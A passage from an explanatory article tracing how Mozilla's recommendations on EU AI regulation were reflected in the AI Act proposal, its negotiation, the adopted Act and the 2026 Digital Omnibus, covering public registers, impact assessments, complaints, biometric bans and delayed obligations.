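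The proposal would help a researcher investigating the software somewhat, because the vendor would have to publish its instructions in the database, including the accuracy figures and the performance for different groups. The researcher could compare these with the city's refusal rates, if the city released them. The database would exclude the instructions for police and migration systems. In every case, the researcher would lack access to the training data and the logs, and would have to find out from each city whether it used the product. Under Mozilla's requests, the researcher might have been able to inspect or audit the software.

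This assumes the city started using the software after the new rules took effect. The rules would not cover an older system unless its design or purpose changed significantly.

### Did Mozilla influence the proposal?

Mozilla (2021) welcomed the draft on the day it appeared, but said much remained to be clarified. Raegan MacDonald, by then Mozilla's director of global public policy, was pleased that "several of our recommendations to the Commission are reflected in the proposal", without saying which. MacDonald praised the public register and the notices for chatbots and deepfakes, but thought some of the safeguards and red lines "leave a lot to be desired". Mozilla also expected the register's value to depend on what information it contained, and the missing entry for the city in the benefits example supports this.

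About a year later, Mozilla's senior policy researcher Maximilian Gahntz described the connection more strongly, writing that the Commission had "incorporated a number of components Mozilla previously advocated for". Gahntz named wide enforcement powers for regulators, a more developed risk-based approach, and better scrutiny by regulators and the public. The draft supports the first two and, for regulators, the third, but it gave the public only a database and some notices.

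The Commission had already proposed record-keeping, notices telling people when they are dealing with a machine, human oversight and checks after sale in the White Paper. The agreement between Mozilla's response and the AI Act proposal on these measures therefore does not show that Mozilla caused it, though Mozilla's support may have made them easier to keep.

The public database is a better candidate, because it was new in 2021 and Mozilla had asked for something similar. But Access Now had also asked for public registers in its *Submission to the Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and the Commission's version matched neither request because it recorded products but not the public bodies using them. The bans may also have come from elsewhere, since EDRi and Access Now had named specific uses to prohibit and Mozilla had not.

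The Commission also listened to institutions more powerful than Mozilla. In October 2020 the European Council, made up of EU heads of state or government, called for a clear determination of which AI applications are high-risk. That call could explain the move to a list at least as well as Mozilla's questions. The same month, the European Parliament adopted a resolution that included its own draft of a law on AI ethics. The Commission received more than 130 further comments on its early outline of the proposal and held workshops.

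EDRi, Access Now and Liberties all asked for mandatory impact assessments, but the Commission included none, so broad support did not guarantee success. The Commission's memorandum summarises respondents' views by group and names no individual organisation. Crediting Mozilla with a particular provision would require more direct evidence, such as an internal draft that changed in response to its filing or an official's account of why the draft changed.

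## What happened to the requests the proposal left out?

The 2021 proposal did not require impact assessments or registration by the public bodies that use AI, and it gave affected people no way to complain. The Parliament and the Council added all three, along with a right to an explanation, before they adopted the AI Act in 2024. The duties to assess and register fall mainly on public bodies, so they don't apply to most private companies that use high-risk AI. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties to December 2027, so several of the new protections have no practical effect yet.

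### Mozilla's advice during the negotiations

In April 2022 Gahntz set out what Mozilla wanted lawmakers to change. The draft placed most duties on providers, who often do not know what their customers will do with a system. Gahntz gave the example of OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. A customer could use it to summarise a short story, at little risk, or to assess student essays, which the draft treated as high-risk. Some governments and members of the Parliament wanted to free developers from all responsibility for such uses, which Gahntz called "an enormous handout" to some of the industry's most successful companies. Mozilla proposed making deployers responsible for how they used a system and requiring developers to give deployers what they needed to comply.

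Gahntz also wanted every deployer of a high-risk system, public or private, to register its purpose and the context of its use. He wanted the public database to include serious incidents and malfunctions. He also wanted individuals to be able to complain to a national authority, along with consumer groups and trade unions acting for them or in the public interest. The Parliament's lead committees had already drafted a complaint procedure and a duty for public authorities to register, so on these two points Mozilla asked lawmakers to extend their own plans.

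The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) welcomed the complaint procedure, the registration duty for public authorities, and new duties for developers of foundation models. These are large models that other companies adapt to many purposes, such as those behind ChatGPT. It criticised the Parliament for weakening the process for deciding which systems are high-risk.

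Two months later Mozilla wrote to the Parliament's negotiators. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) argued that only a model's original developer can deal with some of its risks. The Council's text would have let developers avoid responsibility by ruling out high-risk uses in a "boilerplate legal disclaimer", and Mozilla wanted that loophole closed. It also warned that developers often write the benchmarks for their own models, and that a duty to consult independent experts would mean little unless the law defined independence.

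Mozilla wanted lighter duties for open-source developers, who publish their work for others to use and change. Mozilla's *Openness and AI*, from the same summer, argued that openness makes compliance easier for everyone else, because anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public. But companies could also call a model "open" to escape scrutiny. Mozilla therefore asked for a strict definition of open source, a list of the components a developer must release, and clear criteria, including revenue, for when a project counts as commercial. Mozilla was building open-source AI itself, but told the negotiators it was not seeking an exemption for its own commercial activities.

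### Foundation models in the adopted Act

Mozilla got much of what it wanted on foundation models, which the adopted Act calls general-purpose AI models. Their developers must document them, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation unless their model is one of the most powerful. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture, but not its training data. The Act sets no revenue threshold.

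Article 25 keeps part of the disclaimer. A company that turns a general AI system into a high-risk one becomes the provider, and the original provider must help it comply. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specifies that this help covers documentation, known failures and technical access. But the original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A company that adapts a chatbot to mark essays could therefore lose this help because of a line in the chatbot's terms. The developer of the underlying model would still have its general documentation duties.

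### Deployers and impact assessments

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. *Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that deployers must also tell people when high-risk AI is used in decisions about them. That notice would have helped the rejected claimant in the benefits example.

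Article 27 introduces the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a listed high-risk system, they must describe:

- how, how often and for how long they will use it;
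- which groups it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints.

They send the results to the national authority that supervises the market. The public sees at most a summary in the EU database.

Article 27 of the AI Act only partly meets Mozilla's 2020 request for assessments during product design. By the time a city carries out its assessment, the vendor has usually finished the software. The city can still decide not to use the software, but Article 27 does not require it to stop, whatever the results. Most private employers that screen job applicants with AI do not have to carry out an assessment. National governments may be able to fill some of these gaps. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an academic article, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum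 and that member states may demand stricter scrutiny from public bodies before they deploy AI.

The Omnibus kept the assessment but reduced the paperwork by letting deployers copy in, or refer to, relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. A deployer that relies too heavily on the data protection assessment could overlook harms that have little to do with personal data.

### The public register

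Mozilla's request for government registers of public-sector AI came closest to being fully met. The European Commission's text of Article 49 requires public authorities to record their use of listed high-risk systems in the EU database. The version of Article 71 on ai-act-law.eu requires the entries to be public and machine-readable. A researcher could therefore find out which cities use a product without asking each one.

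The main exception covers law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Authorities register these systems in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The exception covers these whole fields, even where publishing a particular entry would do no harm, though secrecy may be reasonable where publication would help suspects evade the police. AI used to run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, goes into national registers.

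The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database confirm that private deployers do not have to register, so lawmakers did not meet Mozilla's wider 2022 request. Lawmakers also did not make incident reports public through the database.

The register is also a check on the weaker classification process that Mozilla had criticised in 2023. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system.

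In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this registration duty. The EU's data protection bodies advised against it because it would reduce accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. In EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals argued that companies would gain almost nothing from the change. The German AI industry association KIBV (2026) welcomed the proposal, which it had asked for.

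As a compromise, the European Union kept the registration duty in the final Omnibus, calling registration crucial for public accountability, but deleted two items from the form. These were the provider's short summary of why it considered the system not to be high-risk and the list of countries where the system was available. The public will still see which exemption a provider has claimed, but only authorities that ask will see the reasons.

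### Complaints, explanations and collective action

Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the market authority under Article 85. This includes the consumer groups and unions that Gahntz had in mind. But according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision. Complainants have stronger rights under the GDPR, where a data protection authority must tell them the outcome and they can go to court if it does nothing. The European Commission's *Recital 170* page justifies the Act's more modest right by saying that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". Mozilla had doubted in 2020 that individual remedies were enough.

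PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces parts of the Act, opened its own complaint forms in 2026. Under the Omnibus, the office supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, where much of the consumer technology Mozilla works on is found. But complainants will often have few rules to cite, because negotiators dropped the Parliament's proposal to class the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk in the final negotiations.

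Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Karolina Iwańska, one of the Mozilla fellows, wanted something close to this in 2020. The right's value will depend on how much the deployer knows about the software.

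The AI Act meets Mozilla's request for collective action, but only for consumers. Article 110 adds the Act to the laws that approved organisations can enforce under the EU's directive on representative actions. A consumer association could ask a court to stop a lender's unlawful use of AI and order compensation for the borrowers. The directive protects consumers against businesses, so it would be of little use to benefit claimants in a dispute with their city.

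### Biometric systems

Lawmakers went further on biometrics than Mozilla had asked in 2020. Article 5 of the adopted Act bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and the use of biometric data to infer people's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

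Police may still use live identification in public places for much the same purposes as in the 2021 proposal. When they look for suspects, the offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. Before using a system, police must normally assess its impact on fundamental rights and register it. The ban still doesn't cover private companies or police searches of recorded footage, so EDRi did not get the complete ban it wanted.

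The Act also settles much of Mozilla's question about voices. Its definition of biometric data no longer requires that the data can be used to identify someone. A call centre may still analyse callers' voices for anger, but it must now tell them it is doing so. It may not analyse its own staff's voices this way without a medical or safety reason.

### The delay of 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The provisions that matter most for Mozilla's requests now start on these dates:

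| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on biometric practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Collective action for consumers (Article 110) | 27 July 2026 |
| Registration, complaints and explanations (Articles 49, 85 and 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer duties and impact assessments for listed uses (Articles 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer duties for AI in regulated products (Article 26) | 2 August 2028 |

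The August 2026 date is less significant than it looks because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. Until then, public bodies probably have nothing to register, and there are no decisions people can demand an explanation for. People can already complain about breaches of the bans and the transparency rules.

The EU said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards companies need were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what a broad requirement such as adequate accuracy means for its product, and may have to redo the work later. KIBV supported the Commission's original plan to link the start of the duties to the availability of such support, but lawmakers chose fixed dates for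 legal certainty.

These reasons are more convincing for providers than for deployers. A city does not need a technical standard to work out which residents its software will affect and how they can complain. The questionnaire that the AI Office has to prepare would help, but preparing it is a much smaller task than writing standards for accuracy or cybersecurity.

According to BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), consumer organisations objected that reopening the law would create uncertainty and undermine the efforts of companies that had already prepared. Amnesty International, EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups urged lawmakers to reject the deal, which they said encouraged industry lobbying against rights protections.

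Soares (2026) pointed out in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delay may also have permanent effects. The high-risk rules still exempt older systems whose design does not change significantly. Under the Omnibus, a provider that has sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same model. Recruitment software launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for as long as its design remains essentially the same. The extra sixteen months give providers time to release more such systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the problem mainly concerns the private sector.

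### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission had promised separate rules on liability, and in September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm, a link that victims often cannot prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

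The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It covers software and makes defects easier to prove. But it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help someone who loses a job or a benefit because of a biased algorithm.

### What Mozilla asks for now

In October 2025, Mozilla addressed the burden of proof in consumer law in *Pathways to a Fairer Digital World*, a paper on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. Mozilla proposed that large platforms should have to show that their designs are fair, for example through independent audits. It also asked for regular audits of online advertising for bias, stronger enforcement, and a ban on personalisation based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. These proposals continue its 2020 requests for accountability and scrutiny.

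Much of the paper concerns competition. Mozilla objected that Microsoft's assistant Copilot sends web searches through Microsoft's own search engine and browser, even if the user prefers others. It wanted people to be able to choose and replace their AI agents, the programs that carry out tasks for them. Mozilla used "contestability" in 2020 to refer to redress, but it now uses "contestable markets" to mean markets in which users can switch and new companies can enter. Mozilla has a commercial interest in such markets, because Firefox competes with the browsers that Microsoft, Apple and Google build into their operating systems.

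The paper appeared a month before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, but it addressed the wider campaign to simplify EU rules. Mozilla supported simplification as a goal but was concerned that some stakeholders had exploited it to promote "a 'deregulation' agenda" that would weaken consumer protection.

Openness is even more prominent in Mozilla's other 2025 statements. Replying to a White House request for views on AI policy, Mozilla named openness, competition and accountability as its priorities. It asked for public computing resources and opposed export controls on open-source AI. It preferred measures against particular harms to general restrictions on AI models. This is compatible with its 2020 position but puts more emphasis on the limits of regulation.

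In November 2025 Mozilla and dozens of other organisations sent European leaders an open letter, *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*. They asked for funding, computing power, public data and training for open-source AI. They also asked governments to stop favouring proprietary technology when buying AI, whereas in 2020 Mozilla and its partners had wanted procurement contracts that made vendors more accountable to the public. The letter presented independent audits as a benefit of open source and did not ask for impact assessments, registers or redress.

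The signatories included AlgorithmWatch and KIBV, which signed as the German AI Association, its English name. Within months, the two were on opposite sides of the dispute over the Omnibus.
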